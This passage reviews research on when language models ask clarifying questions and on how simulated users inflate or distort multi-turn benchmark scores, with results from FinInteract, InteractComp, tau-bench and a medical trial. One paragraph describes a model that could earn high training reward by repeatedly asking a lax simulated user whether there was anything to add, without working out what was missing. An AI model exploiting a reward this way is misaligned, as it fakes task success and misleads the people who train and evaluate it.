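The instruction to answer may also have discouraged the models from asking. The paper's appendix lists a run with a "refuse if ambiguous" setting but doesn't explain the setting. GPT-4.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 52.0% in that run and 53.2% in the main run, so it probably still answered nearly all of them. Most of the models tested are now old.

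Giving the models Wikipedia passages made them less likely to ask. GPT-4o's accuracy on clear questions rose from 38% to 64%, but the share of ambiguous questions it recognized fell from 80% to 62%. According to the paper, this is because models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. If so, an assistant that searches before replying may be especially likely to miss a question's second meaning.

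People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines recorded conversations in which people working on a task together rarely asked about an ambiguous reference. They usually acted on a guess, although some of the misunderstandings caused trouble later. Language models sometimes asked where the people had not. Guessing is reasonable when the other person will see the result immediately and can correct it.

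A model can also state its assumption and answer. "Assuming you mean the 1967 film, Sterling Holloway" lets the user spot a mismatch without an extra turn. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, classifies this separately from asking a question and from showing no awareness of the gap. A test that counts only clarifying questions would score a stated assumption the same as a blind guess.

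### Choosing what to ask and when to stop

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* tests models on problems with a known minimal sufficient set, the smallest group of missing facts that settles the answer. On logic problems, models almost never put the number of missing facts at zero, but they underestimated it. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high.

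The models were also poor at identifying which facts they needed. No model named the exact set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only modestly. The same models solved the problems when given the missing facts, so reasoning was not the obstacle.

A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. The researchers compared conversations in which the first question asked for a needed fact with those in which only the second did. For 12 of 14 models, the share of conversations in which the model ended up with enough information differed by no more than five percentage points between the two groups.

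Stopping early mattered more. Across models, the correlation between the number of turns and ending with enough information rose from 0.19 for problems with one missing fact to 0.66 for problems with the most missing facts. Part of this rise is expected, because a model that stops after two questions usually can't have collected three facts.

The order of questions can matter too. In a set of problems based on clinical guidelines, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. Models that asked in the guideline's order gave correct final answers more often, even among conversations in which the model had obtained every necessary fact. But the order may not be the cause, because a model that understands the guideline is likely both to ask in the right order and to reach the right diagnosis.

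*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested search agents, which can search the web and ask the user yes-or-no questions. Each of its 210 questions describes a little-known target using only features it shares with something popular. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a very fast projectile and the other side tries to intercept it. This sounds like baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which defenders block a plastic puck with wooden boards. In one failed attempt, the model asked four questions and ran three searches, all about features of ice hockey, then answered "Ice Hockey".

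GPT-5 scored highest of the 17 models, at 13.7%, compared with 67.9% when it received the hidden details at the start. (The paper's summary compares the 13.7% with 71.5%, which is the score of a different model, OpenAI's o3.) Letting the user reply in full sentences raised GPT-5's score to 25.7%, so the yes-or-no format explains only part of the gap. GPT-5 scored 25.2% when it could ask but not search. Searching may have used up some of its ten rounds, or turned up a plausible wrong answer that stopped it from asking.

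Deng and colleagues attribute 70.5% of GPT-5's failures to answering after asking few or no questions. In most of Claude Sonnet 4's failures, the model asked and searched but still settled on the wrong candidate.

Forcing the models to ask more questions helped some but not all of them. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 scored between 14% and 20% when it decided for itself how much to ask, and 40% when it had to ask at least eight questions. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from at most 8% to at most 18%, and GPT-4o-mini's did not improve. GPT-4o-mini already asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-5 without being forced to, but its questions were much less useful.

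These scores are low partly by design. The researchers revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking, and the popular candidate is always wrong. The 13.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often a search agent would satisfy ordinary users.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that turn requests into database queries. The agents tended to stop asking too early, and making them continue improved the results, though the gains shrank as they asked more. With a target of ten questions per request, an agent asked an average of 4.8 questions that addressed a known ambiguity, 2.9 about details that were not critical and 1.8 that the user could not answer.

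### Using the reply

Asking a good question doesn't help if the model can't use the reply to answer the original question. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tried to measure this step separately. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about financial tables. Before training, the models almost never asked when they should have. Afterwards, Llama asked on 68% of the ambiguous turns and Qwen on 71%, and both still answered nearly all the clear questions directly.

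Their final answers improved much less. When Llama correctly chose to ask, it gave the right final answer only 28% of the time, and Qwen 18%. Llama therefore got about 0.68 × 0.28 = 19% of the ambiguous turns right, and Qwen about 13%.

Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is the main bottleneck, but their figures combine failures to use the missing information with failures to ask for it. The simulated user gives the missing information only if the model's question means the same as the dataset's own clarifying question, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". Asking about the wrong thing still counts as correctly choosing to ask, so some of the failures in the 28% and 18% come from bad questions. They acknowledge that models may ask the wrong question but don't report how often this happened.

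*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports a cleaner test. The researchers gave several models transcripts of completed Twenty Questions games, in which another model had asked yes-or-no questions to identify an object, and had each model make the final guess. The stronger models identified the object more often. Since all of them saw the same questions and replies, the difference must come from how well each model used the information or from what it already knew about the objects.

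Better detection of missing information would not remove this problem. In the muffin-sale experiment and others like it, Kamiński and colleagues guided the model's questions with either their activation probe or the true labels. The share of conversations that ended correctly differed by no more than eight percentage points between the two. They conclude that most of the remaining failures come from how models use a clarification.

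### When permission to ask lowers accuracy

Wang and colleagues regraded replies to FinInteract's 173 questions about company filings against two reference answers. FinInteract also has an interactive version, in which the model can ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions. The user answers from the hidden note that specifies the intended reading of the question. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly for that reading.

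| Model | Passage, no asking | May ask | Must ask four questions | Note supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 1.5 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.3 | 11.6 | not tested | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35.8 | 28.9 | not tested | 91.9 |

All five models scored above 90% when they received the note, but none of the models tested on the full set scored above 28.9% when they had to obtain the information themselves. A benchmark of complete questions would therefore greatly overstate how these models perform for such users, even if the users were willing to answer questions. A single-turn test of the original questions would instead understate GPT-5's performance, because its score roughly tripled when it could ask questions.

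Of the 16 models that Wang and colleagues tested, nine did worse when they could ask for missing information, and two did no better or worse. But seven of the 16, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, were tested on only 50 questions. Five of those seven got worse, by between one and four questions each, which could easily be chance. The drops in accuracy for GPT-4o and the larger Qwen models are better evidence that letting a model ask can make it less accurate.

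Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44%, the highest score with asking, but the 50-question scores also aren't comparable with those from the full set of 173. GPT-5 scored 34% on a 50-question sample and only 20.2% on the full set. The newest models in the comparison came out before October 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

GPT-4o asked follow-up questions on 99% of the benchmark questions, with an average of 4.7 each, so it was not reluctant to ask. In 87% of its failures, it declined to commit to an answer, for example by requesting the exact period after the user had already replied. GPT-5-mini ended 63% of its conversations on an open-ended question, which the user could not answer because replies were limited to yes or no. It still got none of 50 questions right when the user could reply freely, so the yes-or-no format was not its only problem.

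Wang and colleagues argue that models usually ask about the right thing and then fail to use the reply. They classify 67% of GPT-5's conversations and 89% of GPT-4o's this way. These figures depend on a generous definition of a good question, which only has to mention the right kind of ambiguity somewhere. The first question focused mainly on the right kind in only 6% of GPT-5's cases and 4% of GPT-4o's. A question may ask about the part of the company, the period and the accounting method all at once, and a "no" doesn't reveal which one was wrong. Many of the failures they attribute to not using the reply could therefore come from unclear questions.

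People found the test hard too. Two annotators with knowledge of finance answered 50 of the questions. For each one, they had a passage containing both figures and could ask the user one yes-or-no question. They got 30% right. Choosing at random between the two figures would have given 50%, so they must often have asked about something else and then assumed the default reading, which is never the one the user wants in FinInteract. A score of 28.9% is therefore poor, but close to the annotators' score.

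Forcing GPT-5 to ask four questions on FinInteract reduced its score from 20.2% to 1.5%, although forced questions had helped it on InteractComp. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra questions used up its limited rounds. The tasks also differ, since many FinInteract questions need only one well-aimed clarification, whereas identifying an obscure sport in InteractComp may take several facts.

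### Right answers without the missing facts

Final accuracy can also hide a model's failure to ask for missing information. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, which pairs complete questions with degraded versions. One complete question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for the most likely diagnosis given the findings from his heart tracing. The degraded version says only that a patient has chest pain and asks for a diagnosis from the tracing. A checklist records the missing items, such as the patient's age and the pattern on the tracing.

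The main test has 400 degraded questions, 100 from each of four existing benchmarks in maths, medicine, science and general reasoning. The model has three turns and must answer by the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 86% and 95% on the complete benchmarks and 57% on the degraded questions. It obtained every item on the checklist in only 12% of cases, so it must have answered at least 44% of the questions correctly without all the missing information. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since the medical and science questions are multiple choice. In other cases, the removed detail may not have affected the answer.

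Zhao and colleagues also ran a stricter two-turn version, in which the first reply had to be a clarifying question. Gemini's accuracy fell from 57% to 6%. Much of this drop probably reflects the rule rather than Gemini's ability, because a correct immediate answer gets no credit even though a user would have been happy with it. In a companion test, which used questions containing false claims, Gemini broke the same rule by answering immediately in 387 of 400 cases.

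*AM-Bench* (2026) also compares complete and underspecified versions of the same task, but for agents. It counts an explicit request for needed information as clarification even if nobody replies, so it measures the decision to ask separately from what happens next.

### When a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question takes the user's time, so a fair score should charge for it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. Let *p* be the chance that an immediate guess is what the user wanted, *u* the chance that the model ends with the right answer if it asks first, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is better when

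*u* − *c* > *p*.

The table applies this to the question about who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, with an invented cost of 0.10.

| Users who mean the default film (*p*) | Right after asking (*u*) | Value of guessing | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.85 | Ask |
| 90% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.85 | Guess |
| 70% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.50 | Guess |

The last row describes a model that uses replies so badly that it should not ask even if asking places no burden on the user. GPT-4o fit this description on FinInteract, where asking lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Asking raised GPT-5's accuracy by 13.8 points, so it was worthwhile if the burden of the whole exchange on the user was less than 13.8% of the value of a right answer.

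If a wrong answer does harm *w* instead of being worth 0, the condition becomes

(*u* − *p*)(1 + *w*) > *c*.

With *w* = 3, asking is better in the second row as well, because 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is more than 0.10.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* builds such costs into a benchmark. Each conversation earns

reward = success − cost − penalties.

Success is 1 if the model identifies what the user meant and 0 otherwise. The benchmark deducts more from the reward when the model produces more text. It also penalizes questions that don't address a real ambiguity and questions asked after the meaning is clear, among other things. It calculates regret as the reward of a reference strategy minus the model's reward.

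In the first row of the Jungle Book table, a perfect strategy would ask one question, always get the answer right and earn 0.90. A model that guesses earns 0.70 on average, so its regret is 0.20. A model that asks two questions and then answers correctly earns 0.80, so its regret is 0.10.

The next table shows four models' results on questions with several possible meanings, with a cooperative user and at most five turns for questions.

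| Model | Success | Average turns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | −4.24 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout would tie on accuracy alone, but Llama took nearly twice as many turns and incurred far more penalties.

The very low reward for K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, should be interpreted more cautiously. Its cost per turn was about 12 times GPT-4.1's, which suggests that the cost calculation included its reasoning text as well as its questions. If so, the score mostly reflects computing costs rather than demands on the user's patience.

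The benchmark also treats every listed meaning as equally likely, so a guess on a question with two meanings is right half the time. If 70% of real users mean the same thing, guessing that meaning is right 70% of the time, and the advantage of asking is smaller than the benchmark suggests.

### Training models to ask

Su and Healey found that fine-tuning can quickly teach a model to ask more often. Teaching it to ask useful questions, and only when necessary, is harder. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone led models either to ask about every question or to ask vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Their training method therefore rewards the two skills separately. The reward for asking a useful question depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct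 answer, while the reward for deciding when to ask depends on whether the original question was ambiguous.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with rewards based on the AskBench checklists. The model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a clarifying question that addressed nothing on the checklist. It gained 0.8 for a question that addressed some of the missing items and 1 for one that addressed them all. It gained another point for a correct final answer and lost a point for a wrong one. Accuracy on the degraded questions rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of conversations in which the model obtained all the missing information rose from 21% to 68%.

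Some of the accuracy gain probably came from better answers rather than better questions, because the training also raised the model's score on complete medical questions from 65% to 94%, and a quarter of the degraded questions came from the same benchmark. The rise from 21% to 68% is better evidence that the model learned to ask. A prompt that makes a model ask a batch of questions before answering reached 49% accuracy without any training.

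The trained model also asked when it didn't need to. On IN3, a separate set of instructions for agents, the share of clear tasks it handled without asking fell from 100% to 62.5%. The published percentages fit a test with only eight clear tasks, so this may be a change of three tasks. It is still a reason to report both unnecessary questions and failures to ask. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague IN3 instructions and decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of the vague and clear instructions combined.

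A model can also learn from outcomes without a checklist. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with complete task descriptions, removes some details and rewards a model for how much its questions improve the result. Training with simulated users taught models to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over to human users.

Wang and colleagues found that asking more clarifying questions can raise accuracy on one kind of ambiguous question and lower it on another. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of well-aimed clarifying questions. After training, it asked for clarification every time. On 40 questions where it was unclear which accounting measure the user wanted, accuracy rose from 15% to 60%. On 40 where it was unclear which part of a company the user meant, accuracy fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, because the original model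 had already answered some of them correctly without asking.

They then used the trained model only when the original model would have asked, and otherwise kept the original model's direct answer. Accuracy on the second group recovered to 30%, but accuracy on the first dropped to 35%, erasing more than half of the gain.

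## Simulated users and real users

In most multi-turn tests, a language model plays the user and determines which facts reach the model under test. Replacing that simulated user can change the scores, even if the questions and grading stay the same. Results also vary between human users. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, recorded 909 conversations between people and nine models. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same model, and in 12 of those cases only one person reached the right answer.

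A multi-turn score measures how a model performs with a particular kind of user. A simulated user asking about Housing Benefit would have a list of its age, housing and savings, and would give whichever fact the model requested. A real applicant may not know that savings affect the claim, or may leave after the first reply.

### How simulated users behave differently

A simulated user may volunteer facts, which makes the model look better at obtaining information than it is. Test builders usually forbid this, with mixed success. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the simulated user was told to give one detail at a time. An audit found two or more hidden details in 31% of its answers to one trained assistant and 20% to another, although nearly all concerned topics the assistant had asked about.

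*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user that revealed its next hidden fact whenever the model asked if there was anything to add. A model could earn high rewards in training by repeating that question, without working out what was missing. The researchers switched to a stricter simulated user for training but kept the cooperative one for the main tests.

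Simulated users can also leak the answer, because many are given it. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives the simulated user for maths problems the reference answer and has it judge whether the model is right. The simulated user must not hint at the answer, but it may point out a wrong step, which a person who needed help might not be able to do. In Naik and colleagues' study, the researchers who played the user sometimes gave similar hints.

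*MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks with a simulated user, who may correct a wrong value that the agent states. A bad guess therefore does less harm than it would with someone who didn't notice it. Human reviewers found no rule violations in 97 of 100 of these conversations, which shows that the simulated user followed its instructions, but not that people would behave the same way.

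Real users also write much shorter messages than simulated ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that 29% of people's messages to a customer-service agent had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. People also give up, but the simulated user in Laban and colleagues' sharded conversations never does.

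### Credit for the best of several attempts

Crediting the best attempt, as Laban and colleagues do, can raise a model's score above the accuracy of its final answer. Suppose a model answers after each of three messages, and its chance of being right rises from 20% to 40% to 60% as the facts arrive. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 81%,

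but the last answer is right only 60% of the time. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that has made one mistake tends to repeat it.

Ending the conversation at the first correct answer also hides cases where the model would have changed that answer after receiving more information. Both effects raise the sharded score, whereas the model gets only one attempt at the complete question. The 39% average loss that Laban and colleagues report would therefore probably have been larger if only the final answer had counted.

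*UserBench* (2025), which tests travel planning, has a similar rule in one of its two settings. The model can offer several options for each part of a trip and is scored on the best one, but a real traveler would still have to choose between them. The main results come from the other setting, which avoids this problem by allowing only one option.

### The same customer-service tasks with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured how much these differences matter using tau-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or an online shop. The customer is given written instructions about what they want, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in 165 tasks. Three people did each task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had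 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its 495 conversations with people (95% confidence interval roughly 59% to 68%). Most of the general-purpose simulated users produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 63.6% and 77.8%, although choosing the highest of many results may exaggerate it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer information and cooperate even when the agent makes mistakes. Their evidence about volunteering is mixed. One simulated user, UserLM-8b, included 4.8 identifiers such as order numbers and email addresses per message, compared with 2.6 for people, yet the agent did worse with it. In another example, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o, acting as the customer, took three. Both gave the same name and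 ZIP code when the agent asked, but the agent's first lookup failed in the person's conversation.

A simulated user can also produce realistic success rates without sounding human. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for resembling people's communication style. But when the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its success rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1-point difference between groups of people.

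The people who had the conversations often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be only partly successful or unsuccessful. The 63.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people thought they had got what they wanted. They couldn't see the database, though, so they may have missed some errors.

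In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks from tau-bench and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers note that newer models may have seen the benchmark in training, which could explain part of the difference.

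They then chose 18 tasks for people to try, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where none of five simulated conversations had succeeded to tasks where all five had. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. Participants in the United States averaged 45.2%, so the simulation was only about five points too high overall, but it was much further off at some difficulty levels.

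| Success in five simulated conversations | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. A model with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so it should do better on a second try at tasks chosen because it always failed them, whoever plays the customer. This selection effect can't easily explain the second row, where people did worse than the simulation predicted.

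The error also depended on who took part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to decide who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users and about 24% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 40% of the failures with simulated users and 62% of those with people. The people were playing a role, so they may have made more mistakes than real customers, who usually know what they want and don't have to remember details from instructions.

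The simulated user's instructions may matter as much as the choice of model. *J-tau* (2026) compares two Japanese versions of tau-bench that give the simulated customer different instructions. On the retail tasks, Kimi-K3 scored 49% in one version and 69% in the other, while gpt-oss-20b scored 51% and 38%. Other differences between the versions may have contributed to these gaps.

### Making simulated users more like people

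Dou and colleagues found that simulated users can give more useful results when they imitate particular people. They gave GPT-4o profiles of real users, with traits such as how much each person wrote and how they asked for clarification. In maths tutoring, the model's average message fell from about 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people. The correlation between assistants' ratings in simulated conversations and people's own ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

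However, the researchers derived each profile from the same conversation they were trying to reproduce. If a poor assistant had made someone curt, the profile could make the simulated user curt too, which would raise the correlation. A high correlation also doesn't mean the scores are accurate, since simulated users could inflate every assistant's score by the same amount.

General instructions to act like a person are less reliable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for real people, and the average error in the agent's success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

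Another approach is to train a model on what users write. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, an assistant's score on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The researchers interpret the lower score as more realistic. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested UserLM-8b on tau-bench, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it resembled people less overall than GPT-4o did. Some of the drop may therefore come from UserLM-8b's errors in playing the user.

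Researchers also disagree about how to judge a simulated user. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (November 2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as revealing every requirement at the start, approving broken work or favoring one agent. They then checked whether four existing evaluation methods gave the faulty simulated users lower scores. Two methods detected six of the faults and one detected five, but none of these three detected favoritism. The fourth method, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none of the ten faults.

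Their own method detected all ten faults, but they designed the faults and the method together, and they counted a fault as detected if any of the method's measures fell. Its measures of overall user behavior missed conversations that ended too early. The simulated users normally wrote more messages than real people, so ending the conversations early made them look more realistic.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on apps, documents and other projects. The simulated user from SimulatorArena came closest to ranking nine agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. Its rank correlation of 0.67 means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The researchers' own best simulated user matched general patterns of user behavior more closely but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly.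 The best simulated user for comparing models may therefore differ from the best one for producing realistic conversations.

### Members of the public with medical questions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested what happens when people decide for themselves what to tell a model. The trial randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

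Each participant received up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They had to name medical conditions that might be relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The scenarios included details that didn't matter, so participants had to work out what to mention.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

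| Who had the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated patient using the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A person using the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Testing the models alone overstated people's success at naming a relevant condition by at least 60 percentage points. With simulated patients, the drop from the models' own scores was a little over half as large. Real people also did worse than the models alone at choosing a course of action, but simulated patients scored about the same as the models alone.

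Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to how well people did. Models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were no better a guide. In several cases, models scored above 80% where fewer than 20% of participants succeeded.

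People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming relevant conditions.

Part of the problem was missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The person mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those, either unprompted or because the model asked, but never did in the other nine. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with people, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario.

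Omissions don't explain all of that 26-point loss. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had replied. People named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, about half as often as the models had mentioned one. Misreading explains only part of this drop, because the replies mixed good and bad suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

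These results show that crediting a model for the best of several answers can be misleading. A grader who counted any relevant suggestion would score the conversations at 69%, twice the score of the people using the models.

Clarifying questions would also have had a limited effect because people often did not use the models' suggestions. Even if the models had obtained every necessary fact and mentioned a relevant condition 95% of the time, only about 48% of people would have named one, assuming they still used such suggestions at the same rate. To do much better, the models would also need to make clear which suggestion mattered most.

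The participants were acting out scenarios. People with real symptoms might describe them better, or be too frightened to describe them well. The conversations took place from August to October 2024, so current models might ask more useful questions and give clearer advice.

### Whether simulations understate real failures

Laban and colleagues argue that real conversations probably go wrong more often than their simulated ones. Their simulated user never misunderstands the model or gives up in frustration, and eventually supplies every fact. The test is also easier because they score the model on its best attempt. The medical trial supports this view, since people did worse than simulated patients on both measures.

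But some rules make simulated conversations harder than real ones. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that revealing at most one fact per message may be unrealistic and adversarial. If a model asks how much Josh paid for his house and how much he spent on repairs, the simulated user can answer only one of the questions, while a real person would probably answer both. The "irrelevant" replies in Su and Healey's tests and the yes-or-no limit in FinInteract also make the task harder, since most people would try to be more helpful.

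A simulated user can follow its rules correctly and still be unrealistic. When Laban and colleagues checked several hundred of their conversations by hand, they found errors by the simulated user or the grading system in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the model in fewer than 2%. However, they did not have people work through the same problems, so the loss with real users could be larger or smaller than the 39% they measured.
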